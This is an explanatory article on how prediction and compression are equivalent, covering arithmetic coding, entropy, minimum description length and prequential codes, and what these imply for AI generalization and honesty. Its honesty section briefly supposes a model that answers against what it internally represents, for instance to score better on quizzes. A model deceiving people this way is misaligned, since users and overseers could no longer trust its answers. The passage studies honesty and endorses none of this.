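# Prediction, compression and what their equivalence implies for generalization and honesty

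## The argument from compression to trustworthy AI

Lossless compression means rewriting data in fewer symbols so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. In information theory, prediction means assigning probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. These are nearly the same task, because anyone with a good predictor of some data can use it to build a good compressor for that data, and vice versa. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict text, so they are also text compressors.

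Some arguments about AI safety draw far-reaching conclusions from the equivalence of prediction and compression. To compress a huge body of text very well, a system has to find the regularities that produced it, and many of those are facts about the world. A system that compresses well enough has therefore learned how the world works, so it will handle new situations and can tell people what it knows. If this is right, improving predictors will solve much of the problem of building trustworthy AI.

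Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. A predictor with low log loss (the penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened) provides a short code for the data.
2. A short code for the data seen so far means success on more data of the same kind.
3. Short codes come from simple hypotheses, and the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is the true one.
4. Success carries over to unfamiliar data, from sources unlike the training data.
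5. The regularities that a good compressor has found amount to a model of the world.
6. A system that holds a true model of the world says true things, and reports what it represents as the case.

An example from the statistician Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* helps show how the premises are connected. Someone drops an object from various heights and records each height and fall time in a table. Newton's law relates height and time by a quadratic formula, so one can describe the table more briefly than by writing out every digit. The shorter description gives the formula's coefficients, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the formula's predictions.

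A predictor that puts high probability on times near the formula's value achieves the same saving (premise 1), and it should do well on further rows of the table (premise 2). The formula is simple and is also the law that governs the falls (premise 3), and it works for a tower taller than any in the table (premise 4). A system that has found the formula has, in some sense, found gravity (premise 5). If someone asks that system how long a fall from 50 metres takes, we expect it to answer "about 3.2 seconds", because the formula gives that time (premise 6).

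In the falling-objects example, it is easy to miss the separate steps of the argument. The argument about AI replaces the table with the text of the internet and the formula with a neural network, and its premises are claims of different kinds. It is a mathematical fact that low log loss gives a short code. Success on more data of the same kind is a statistical question. Whether simple hypotheses are true depends on the world and on the language used to measure simplicity. Whether success carries over to new data depends on how they differ from the old. The claim about a world model concerns the system's internals, while the claim about truth and honesty concerns its answers to questions. One can accept some of these claims without accepting the rest.

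### Probability as code length

If a predictor gives an event probability $p$, writing that event down takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because three binary digits are enough to name one of eight equally likely outcomes. An event of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, a certain event takes none, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about 10.

The logarithm enters because short codewords are in limited supply. Take Grünwald's alphabet of three symbols, with the codewords 0 for $a$, 10 for $b$ and 11 for $c$. No codeword is the beginning of another, which makes this a prefix code, and a decoder can split a stream of such codewords without any commas. Change the codeword for $c$ to 01 and this breaks down, since 010 could now mean $ab$ or $ca$. So whoever uses 0 as a codeword gives up every other codeword that begins with 0, which is half of all the possibilities. A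 codeword of length 2 uses up a quarter, and so on. The Kraft inequality states the budget: a prefix code with lengths $L(x)$ exists exactly when

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1.$$

For codeword lengths of 1, 2 and 2, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the maximum for a prefix code. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would give 1.25, so no prefix code can have them.

Codes and probability distributions can be converted into each other because both divide a total of 1 among outcomes. Any code with lengths $L(x)$ gives probabilities $P(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, which may add up to less than 1 if the code leaves some possible codewords unused. Any probabilities $P(x)$ give a code with lengths $-\log_2 P(x)$, rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds less than one bit in total if the code is designed for a whole sequence at once, and Grünwald ignores it, as most of the field does.

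The same budget implies that most data do not compress. For any code fixed in advance, at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all strings of a given length can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. If a string records tosses of a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A large saving is therefore evidence of real regularity in the data, but only if the code was fixed in advance, because anyone who already knows the string can design a code that gives it the codeword 1.

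### Entropy and cross-entropy

Entropy is the average code length per symbol when the code fits the source perfectly:

$$H(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(-\log_2 P(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose a source emits independent 0s and 1s, with a 1 appearing one time in five. An ideal code uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0, an average of 0.72 bits per symbol, which is the source's entropy. Ten thousand symbols take about 7,200 bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, a result now called the source coding theorem.

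Cross-entropy is the average code length when the symbols come from $P$ but the code comes from some other distribution $Q$, such as a predictor's guesses:

$$H(P,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(-\log_2 Q(x)\bigr).$$

A predictor that treats the source above as a fair coin uses 1 bit per symbol, which saves nothing. One that has the bias backwards, and expects a 1 four times in five, uses 1.92 bits per symbol, so its output is nearly twice as long as the original file. Cross-entropy is never below entropy, and the two are equal only when $Q$ matches $P$. The gap between them, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra length per symbol caused by wrong probabilities, and is 0.28 bits for the fair-coin predictor. A learner that reaches the minimum cross-entropy must therefore assign the source's own probabilities.

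### What a language model minimizes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of $-\log Q(\text{actual next token})$ over an enormous body of text. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it gave the whole phrase probability 1/64, and the phrase takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to encode. The total loss on a text is therefore its code length given the model, not counting the bits needed to write down the model itself. In this sense, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, call ordinary language-model training "a maximum-compression objective".

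That describes pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers of chat assistants then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a score for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that made ChatGPT well known, developers use people's judgments of sample outputs to train a reward function, which then scores the model's outputs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this account of it in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*.

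The two stages pursue different quantities. In pretraining the text is fixed, and the loss depends on how much probability the model gave it. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text, and training raises the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[\,r(y)\,],$$

where $y$ is an output of the model and $r(y)$ its score. There is no fixed body of data here whose code length the reward measures. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe this kind of training as rewarding outputs for "their downstream effects on evaluator preferences". Results about code length therefore apply to the pretrained predictor directly. To apply them to a finished assistant one has to say something about what the later training did.

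### Calibrated, truthful and honest

The argument's conclusion is that a good predictor is trustworthy, and "trustworthy" covers at least three properties. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten. A statement is truthful if it matches the facts. A system is honest if its claims match what it internally represents as true.

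Suppose a model is trained only on text from a flat-earth forum, where "the shape of the Earth is" continues with "flat" in 90% of posts and with "round" in the other 10%. A model that gives "flat" probability 0.9 and "round" probability 0.1 is perfectly calibrated about the text and has the lowest possible log loss at that point, 0.47 bits on average. A model that gave "round" probability 0.99 would average about 6 bits. But if someone takes the calibrated model's likelier continuation, "flat", as its answer to a question about the Earth, that answer is false.

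Owain Evans points out this gap between text and subject matter in *Truthful and honest AI*. The probability of rain next week according to a model can differ from the probability the model assigns to the string "Next week it will rain". Log loss on text rewards calibration about strings.

Whether the forum model is honest when it answers "flat" depends on something that neither the text nor the planet settles, namely what the model represents. The four combinations are:

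| The model represents the Earth as | It answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | "flat" | no | yes |
| flat | "round" | yes | no |
| round | "flat" | no | no |
| round | "round" | yes | yes |

Evans illustrates the second row with a system that believes the Earth is flat but answers "round" to do better on science quizzes. The third row would describe a forum model that had worked out the Earth's real shape, perhaps from members' complaints about flight times, but still answered as the members do.

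The table leaves out the possibility that the model represents only what people write about the Earth's shape, and not the shape itself. In that case, it is unclear what honesty would require. Evans raises the same difficulty about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", does it know that the answer is yes?

Authors define "honest" differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that the prior, the class of models and the data determine the system's answers, and the effects those answers will have do not influence them. Their definition concerns how a system produces its answers, whereas Evans's compares what a system asserts with what it believes. Under both definitions, an honest system can be wrong.

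### Who relies on which premise

The six-step chain is a composite, and the people whose work it draws on each rely on some of the links.

The step from short codes to success on new data is widely accepted in machine learning. Delétang and colleagues write that "a model that compresses well generalizes well". Sutskever goes further and makes a form of the claim that success carries over. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes, he used the idea of compressing two datasets together to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with other tasks.

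He is also the best-known advocate of the premise about world models. He told Patel that a system that predicts the next token well must have understood "the underlying reality" that produced the text. He thought that a network trained on the writing of ordinary people might extrapolate to how a person of much greater insight would behave. He did not offer compression as a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He expected alignment to require a combination of methods, such as searching adversarially for bad behaviour and using one neural network to inspect another.

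Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, focus on the last premise, honest reporting, and treat it as a hope to be examined. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes training a system on questions that humans can answer reliably, in the hope that it learns some simple way to translate its model of the world into language and then answers harder questions honestly too. After years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them expect something like this to work. He worries that "predict how a human would answer" is an equally natural thing to learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, also starts from the premise about world models: a predictor already has to understand the situation,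 so directly translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions about it.

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal relies on the link between short descriptions and truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system that has no goals of its own and outputs only estimates of conditional probabilities. In the July 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues record most of the training text as claims that somebody made, so a line from a flat-earth website enters the data only as a claim made on that website. The system then has to infer which facts lie behind the claims. They expect it to favor true facts because one fact can explain, and so compress, what many sources say in many contexts. They present this as an assumption that experiments should check.

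## Arithmetic coding: turning a predictor into a compressor and back

The argument's first premise, that a predictor with low log loss provides a short code, is a theorem. Arithmetic coding puts it into practice. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) traces the basic idea to Peter Elias in the early 1960s and the first practical techniques to Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco in 1976.

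Arithmetic coding represents a whole message by an interval of numbers between 0 and 1. The more probability the predictor gave to the message, the wider the interval, and it takes fewer digits to point to a wide interval than to a narrow one. The encoder works as follows:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Run the predictor to get a probability for each possible next symbol, and split the interval into one piece per symbol, with widths in proportion to the probabilities.
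3. Keep the piece for the symbol that actually came next.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the message ends.
5. Send a binary fraction that identifies the final interval.

For an example, take the message 1, 1, 0 and a very simple predictor, Laplace's rule. It gives the next symbol a probability of being 1 equal to

$$\frac{\text{ones so far} + 1}{\text{symbols so far} + 2}.$$

Before any symbols arrive, this is 1/2. The lower piece always goes to 0 and the upper to 1, and $[a, b)$ means the numbers from $a$ up to but not including $b$.

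| Symbols so far | Probability of 1 | Current interval | Split at | Next symbol | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | [0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | [1/2, 1) |
| 1 | 2/3 | [1/2, 1) | 2/3 | 1 | [2/3, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 3/4 | [2/3, 1) | 3/4 | 0 | [2/3, 3/4) |

The final interval has width 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. This is the product of the probabilities that Laplace's rule gave to the three symbols, so the width is the probability of the whole message. The ideal code length is $-\log_2(1/12) = 3.58$ bits.

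The encoder can send the four bits 1011. The binary fraction 0.1011 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, and every number whose binary expansion starts with those digits lies in [11/16, 3/4), which is inside the final interval. Three bits would not be enough, because they only narrow a number down to an interval of width 1/8, which is wider than the final interval's 1/12.

Encoding three binary symbols in four bits expands the data, because three symbols are too few for Laplace's rule to pick up any pattern. For 10,000 symbols of which 2,000 are 1s, in any order, the same rule gives a code of about 7,226 bits. An ideal code that used the right proportion from the start would need about 7,219.

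### Decoding, and the two-bit overhead

The decoder runs the same predictor to compute the same splits. It receives 1011, which as a binary fraction is 11/16, or 0.6875. Laplace's rule puts the first split at 1/2, and 0.6875 is above that, so the first symbol is 1. After one 1, the rule puts the next split at 2/3, or about 0.667, and 0.6875 is above that too, so the second symbol is 1. The third split is at 0.75, and 0.6875 is below it, so the third symbol is 0. The encoder didn't have to transmit the probabilities, because the decoder could compute each one from the symbols it had already decoded.

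The decoder still has to stop at the right place, since it could go on splitting the interval forever. Either both sides agree on the message length beforehand, or they reserve a special end-of-message symbol and give it a probability like any other, as Witten and colleagues do.

How much longer than the ideal can the code be? Call the width of the final interval $w$ and use

$$L = \lceil -\log_2 w \rceil + 1$$

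binary digits, where the brackets mean rounding up. Fractions with $L$ digits lie $2^{-L}$ apart, which is at most $w/2$. The interval is therefore at least two such steps wide, and an interval that wide must contain at least one complete step from one fraction to the next. The digits of the fraction at the bottom of that step identify the interval, whatever bits follow them. So the code length is less than $-\log_2 w + 2$. In the example this guarantees 5 bits, and 4 happened to be enough. Averaged over messages from a source, the bound becomes the one that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, state: the expected length is at least the cross-entropy and at most the cross-entropy plus 2 bits.

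Arithmetic coding adds less than 2 bits of overhead to the whole message, whatever its length, because it rounds to whole bits only once, at the end. Huffman coding, an older and better-known method, gives each symbol its own codeword, so it rounds for every symbol. This can waste up to one bit per symbol, and it wastes most when the predictor is nearly certain. If one of two symbols occurs 99% of the time, a million symbols carry about 81,000 bits of information, but Huffman coding needs a million bits because each codeword is at least one bit long. Good predictors are often nearly certain, so the difference matters a great deal for language models.

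The derivation assumes that the encoder can work with exact fractions, but the interval soon becomes too narrow for a computer's ordinary numbers. The encoder avoids this problem by sending bits early. Roweis (2005), in *Arithmetic Coding*, gives the example of the interval [0.625, 0.875). Every number in it starts with a binary 1, so the encoder can send that 1 at once and then rescale the interval. Rounding still adds extra bits as the message grows, but Delétang and colleagues estimate the total to be on the order of $n\,2^{-B}$ bits for $n$ symbols and $B$-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, that is roughly one extra bit per four billion symbols.

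### From codes back to predictors

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor if its code is uniquely decodable, meaning that any string of codewords can be split back into codewords in only one way. This class of codes is wider than the prefix codes described earlier. For example, the codewords 0 and 01 are not a prefix code, since 0 is the beginning of 01, but a decoder can still separate them because every 1 must belong to the 0 before it.

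Kraft's inequality holds for all such codes. To prove it, take a uniquely decodable code with finitely many codewords, the longest of them $L_{\max}$ bits long, and let $K = \sum_x 2^{-L(x)}$. The claim is that $K \le 1$. Raise $K$ to the power $m$ and multiply out. There is now one term for every sequence of $m$ codewords, and the term is $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the total length of the sequence. There are only $2^\ell$ binary strings of length $\ell$, and unique decodability means that no two sequences of codewords produce the same string. So at most $2^\ell$ terms have total length $\ell$, and together they contribute at most 1. The total length can take at most $m L_{\max}$ different values, which gives

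$$K^m \le m\,L_{\max} \quad \text{for every } m.$$

If $K > 1$, the left side would grow exponentially with $m$ and overtake the right side, which grows only linearly, so $K \le 1$. For a code with infinitely many codewords, this bound holds for every finite subset and therefore for the whole code.

Now define $P(x) = 2^{-L(x)}/K$. These numbers add up to 1, so they are a probability distribution, and

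$$-\log_2 P(x) = L(x) + \log_2 K \le L(x).$$

For every message, the log loss of this distribution is at most the code length. To get a next-symbol predictor, let the messages $x$ be all files of some fixed length. The probability that the next symbol is $b$ is the total probability of the files that begin with the symbols so far followed by $b$, divided by the total probability of the files that begin with the symbols so far. Multiplying these fractions over all the symbols in a file gives $P(x)$, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Converting a code into a predictor therefore adds no bits, while the reverse conversion adds less than 2 bits per file.

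Adding up the probabilities of all possible files is hopeless in practice. Delétang and colleagues use a shortcut, which is to compress the text so far with each candidate symbol appended and see how much longer the output gets:

$$\hat P(b \mid x_{<i}) \propto 2^{\,\ell(x_{<i}) - \ell(x_{<i}b)},$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\ell$ the compressed length. A symbol that adds little to the compressed file counts as likely.

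"Language Modeling Is Compression" tests this with gzip, a standard file compressor that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences. The paper gave gzip 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, ending at "he or", and sampled the next 100 bytes one at a time. One sample begins "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof Lo". Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, continued the same passage with "she may use either title" and then discussed hereditary peerages.

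Part of the trouble is that the shortcut looks only one byte ahead, so it misses the whole repeated strings that gzip can encode in few bits. gzip also writes its output in whole bytes, so the lengths for different candidates can differ only by multiples of 8 bits, which makes the probabilities very coarse. And gzip is not a strong predictor. It compresses a large sample of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, or about 2.6 bits per byte. Under the exact conversion, that corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1/6 for the byte that actually comes next.

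### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression* is best known for the opposite conversion, turning large language models into compressors. Delétang and colleagues attached an arithmetic coder to the Chinchilla models and Meta's Llama 2, keeping the models' parameters fixed. They also trained small models on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They tested the compressors on three one-gigabyte files: enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same copy; greyscale patches of photographs from the ImageNet collection; and speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

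The language models processed each file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. For images and sound, the experimenters turned each byte into a text character. A byte has 256 possible values but the models accept only 128 characters, so the experimenters dropped the last bit of each byte and added it to the compressed file without compressing it.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and audio, and LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor like gzip, but stronger. These four compressors ran on whole files.

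| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model trained on enwik8 (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

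Chinchilla 70B was trained on text, yet it compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.) Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model's predictions adapt to the earlier part of each piece while its parameters stay the same. The small model, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. On random bytes, which no compressor can be expected to shrink, Chinchilla 70B's output was 100.8% of the original size.

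The audio result has not generalized well. The speech in that experiment had 8 bits per sample, whereas people normally store audio at 16 or 24. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested the text-trained Llama 2 on speech, music, birdsong and sound effects. Llama 2 compressed worse than FLAC on everything except spoken digits and a library of sound effects, both at 8 bits. The paper's own models, trained on audio, beat FLAC by 18% on average at 16 bits but did 9% worse than it at 24 bits.

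The last column of the table counts the model as part of the compressed file, since the decoder needs the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which makes it impractical for storing one gigabyte of text. It saves 0.24 gigabytes more than gzip on each gigabyte of Wikipedia, so at that rate it would have to compress nearly 600 gigabytes before the savings matched its own size. Delétang and colleagues found that each file size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save. Their small model beats LZMA2 on enwik9 even with its parameters counted, though it was trained on a tenth of that file.

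If we ignored the model's size, a program that contained the file would count as a perfect compressor. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its success on text may come from memorization, and we can't tell how much from the raw compression rate. One way to deal with this is to count the parameters as part of the compressed size. Another is prequential coding, in which the decoder trains its own copy of the model as the data arrive, so nobody has to send the parameters.

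More recent compressors achieve similar rates with much smaller models. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, combined a 135-million-parameter model with several simple predictors that adapt to the file, and compressed enwik8 to 11.7% of its size. Even this model is larger than the file, since its parameters take up 270 megabytes at 2 bytes each and enwik8 is 100 megabytes. Speed is also an obstacle. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, used a half-billion-parameter model to shrink Wikipedia text about sevenfold and Python code elevenfold. After extensive engineering, their compressor reached 181 kilobytes per second at best on a data-centre GPU, several orders of magnitude slower than the widely used compressor zstd. They suggest using it for archives that people write once and seldom read.

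### When encoder and decoder disagree

Arithmetic coding works only if the decoder produces "exactly the same probability distribution" as the encoder at every step, as Witten and colleagues require. Laplace's rule meets this condition easily, but neural networks often do not. Suppose the decoder's machine in the worked example computed 0.62 instead of 2/3 for the second symbol. The decoder would then split the interval at 0.69. Because the encoded number, 0.6875, falls just below that split, the decoder would output 0 where the message had 1 and base all its later predictions on the wrong history.

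Errors in real networks are far smaller than that, but real messages are far longer. Different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding, and the differences spread through the network. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, used Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro, then tried to decompress them with the same model on another MacBook Pro with a different chip. With plain arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly.

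They round the probabilities to a coarse grid so that both machines end up with the same value. A probability near the boundary between two cells could still round differently on the two machines, so the encoder also sends helper bits that tell the decoder which way to round. With a tolerance large enough to cover the differences between the two laptops, every file decoded correctly. In tests on 1,000 Wikipedia articles, rounding at that tolerance raised the compressed size from 7.0% of the original to 20.9%, still less than half the size gzip produced.

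### What the code length leaves out

For a given predictor and sequence, the total log loss in bits and the arithmetic code length differ by at most 2 bits. As we have seen, neither includes the bits needed to describe the predictor itself. They also leave out at least two other things that matter for the argument about AI.

The code length for one sequence carries no information about other data, because it depends only on the probabilities that the predictor gave to the symbols that occurred, after the histories that occurred. Changing the predictor's output for every other history would leave the code for this sequence identical. In practice predictors do not vary so wildly, but they can compress other data much less well. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model trained on enwik8, of the same design as the one in the table. It compressed enwik8 to 18.5% of its original size, against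 49.1% for gzip on the same short pieces. It compressed Python code to 41.0%, while gzip, which has no training, reached 36.7%.

The code length also doesn't determine how the predictor works inside. For example, one program can apply Laplace's rule by keeping two counts and doing one division. Another could treat the symbols as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, start with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, update those weights by Bayes' rule after each toss, and average over them to predict the next one. This average is always (ones so far + 1) / (symbols so far + 2), the same as Laplace's rule. The second program represents a coin and how likely each bias is given the data, while the first only keeps a tally. Both assign the same probabilities to every possible sequence, so their code lengths are identical on any data.

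## Prequential description length: counting the cost of learning

A compressor can appear to compress data well by memorizing it in its model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prevents this by counting the length of the model as part of the description. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data.

The most direct way to do the counting is a two-part code. The sender transmits the parameters $\theta$ of a model, and then the data encoded with that model. The total length is

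$$L_{\text{two-part}}(D) = \min_\theta \bigl[\,L(\theta) - \log_2 P_\theta(D)\,\bigr],$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits that the parameters take under some code fixed in advance.

A sender wants to transmit ten binary symbols, eight of which are 1s. In an example from Grünwald's tutorial, the sender and receiver consider nine coins, whose probabilities of a 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Naming one of the nine takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits, and encoding the ten symbols with the best-fitting coin, 0.8, takes another 7.22. The total of 10.39 bits is slightly more than the 10 bits needed to send the raw sequence. For 10,000 symbols in the same proportion, naming the coin would still take 3.17 bits, out of a total of more than 7,200.

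Neural networks have far too many parameters for this to work well. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) considers CIFAR-10, a standard dataset whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Someone who already has the photographs can write down all the class labels in 166,000 bits without a model. A network with a million parameters, at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits to send before it encodes any labels. Rounding the parameters or deleting the least useful ones helps, but the published methods the paper examined still needed over 14 million bits. It is also unclear how much to round, since coarser parameters take fewer bits to send but predict worse.

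### Sending a model without its parameters

The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") gets around this by never encoding the parameters. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid introduced it independently in the 1980s, Dawid as a way of making forecasts rather than as a code. Its length is

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{\hat\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}(x_i),$$

where $\hat\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ stands for the parameters that some learning algorithm produces from the items before $x_i$. Each item tests the model first and trains it afterwards.

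Suppose the sender has photographs with labels and the receiver has only the photographs. They agree beforehand on a network design, its starting parameters, the training procedure and a seed for any random choices. Then they proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the next label with the current network's probabilities.
2. The receiver runs an identical network, gets the same probabilities and decodes the label.
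3. Both train their networks on all the labels so far, in exactly the same way, and so arrive at the same new parameters.
4. They repeat this until no labels are left.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and a copy of the trained network, although the sender never transmits its parameters. Researchers calculate the description length without sending anything, by recording the network's loss on each item before training on it and adding up the losses.

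Laplace's rule, the predictor from the arithmetic coding example, is a prequential code that learns by counting. The table applies it to ten symbols, eight of them 1s, and also gives the code length under a fixed probability of 0.8 for a 1, which fits all ten best.

| Symbol | Probability under Laplace's rule | Cost in bits | Cost at a fixed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
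| 0 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 2/9 | 2.17 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 7/10 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 8/11 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1/495 | 8.95 | 7.22 |

The probabilities multiply to $1/(11 \times 45) = 1/495$ whatever order the symbols come in, so the code length is $\log_2 495 = 8.95$ bits. That is 1.73 bits more than the 7.22 of the fixed coin. The difference is the regret, the extra code length that comes from learning the coin's bias along the way. Most of it comes early, with 1.30 bits from the first five symbols and 0.43 from the last five.

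Some regret is unavoidable. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten symbols has a best-fitting coin, and the probabilities that these coins give their own sequences add up to 4.66. The probabilities behind any code add up to at most 1. So on at least one sequence, every code must use at least $\log_2 4.66 = 2.22$ bits more than the best-fitting coin. Laplace's rule does worst on ten identical symbols, where it uses 3.46 bits and the best-fitting coin uses none.

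### Half a logarithm per parameter

The regret of 1.73 bits is close to $\tfrac12 \log_2 10 = 1.66$. For the 10,000 symbols with 2,000 1s in the arithmetic coding example, the regret is 6.6 bits, and $\tfrac12 \log_2 10{,}000$ is also 6.6. In general, a model with $k$ parameters has a regret of about

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits on $n$ items, plus a constant.

The case of one parameter, the mean, shows where this comes from. After $i$ items, the squared error of the estimated mean is on average the variance of the data divided by $i$. This error lengthens the code for the next item by about the squared error divided by twice the model's variance, measured in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the model is right, the two variances cancel and leave $1/(2i)$ nats. Adding this up over $n$ items gives about $\tfrac12 \ln n$ nats, or $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits.

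The cancellation fails if the model has the wrong variance. For example, the Poisson model of counts assumes that the variance equals the mean. If the real variance is four times the mean, the regret grows four times as fast. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, prove that no other way of estimating the parameter reliably avoids this, although predictions slightly outside the model can. Coin flips are an exception, because the mean of a 0-or-1 variable determines its variance.

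The formula estimates regret poorly for deep networks, which break most of its assumptions. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, it gives a regret of 7.8 million bits, but the actual figure, discussed below, is under 50,000.

### The area under the learning curve

The prequential code length is the area under the curve of a learner's loss on each new item, plotted against the number of items it has already seen. If two networks' losses both fall linearly from 3.3 bits per label to 0.5, one over 1,000 labels and the other over 10,000, their final losses are the same. But the first network's code is 1,400 bits longer than if it had started at its final loss, and the second's is 14,000 bits longer.

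This upper area is a popular estimate of how much information the trained model contains. Both *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) use versions of it, though the latter calls its version "not rigorous". The difficulty is that every bit in the message encodes a data item, and no separate part describes the parameters. The receiver still ends up with the parameters, so the message must contain that information.

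Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make this precise for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They use an ideal code for trained networks, tailored to the ones that a given training procedure tends to produce. If the procedure has no leftover randomness, the average regret is at least the average length of the final parameters in that code. They derive a bound on test error from this. Their proof needs a condition that nobody can check directly for real networks, and that fails when a network fits badly. Three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, had negative regret, which can't be a code length because code lengths are never negative.

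If a language model sees each text only once during pretraining, its prequential code length can be read from the training losses. The loss on each batch is computed before the model trains on that batch, so the area under the training curve is a code length for the whole training corpus. This code would not include the 140 gigabytes of parameters that made Chinchilla 70B impractical as a compressor, but the receiver would have to repeat the entire training run to decode it.

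### Two ways to subtract: random labels

How much of a prequential code length is the cost of learning? The answer depends on what one subtracts. Write $\theta^*$ for the final trained parameters. Regret subtracts what the final model pays on the same data:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}}(D) - L_{\theta^*}(D).$$

Excess description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, introduced, subtracts what the final model would pay on the same amount of fresh data:

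$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}}(D) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new items from the same source.

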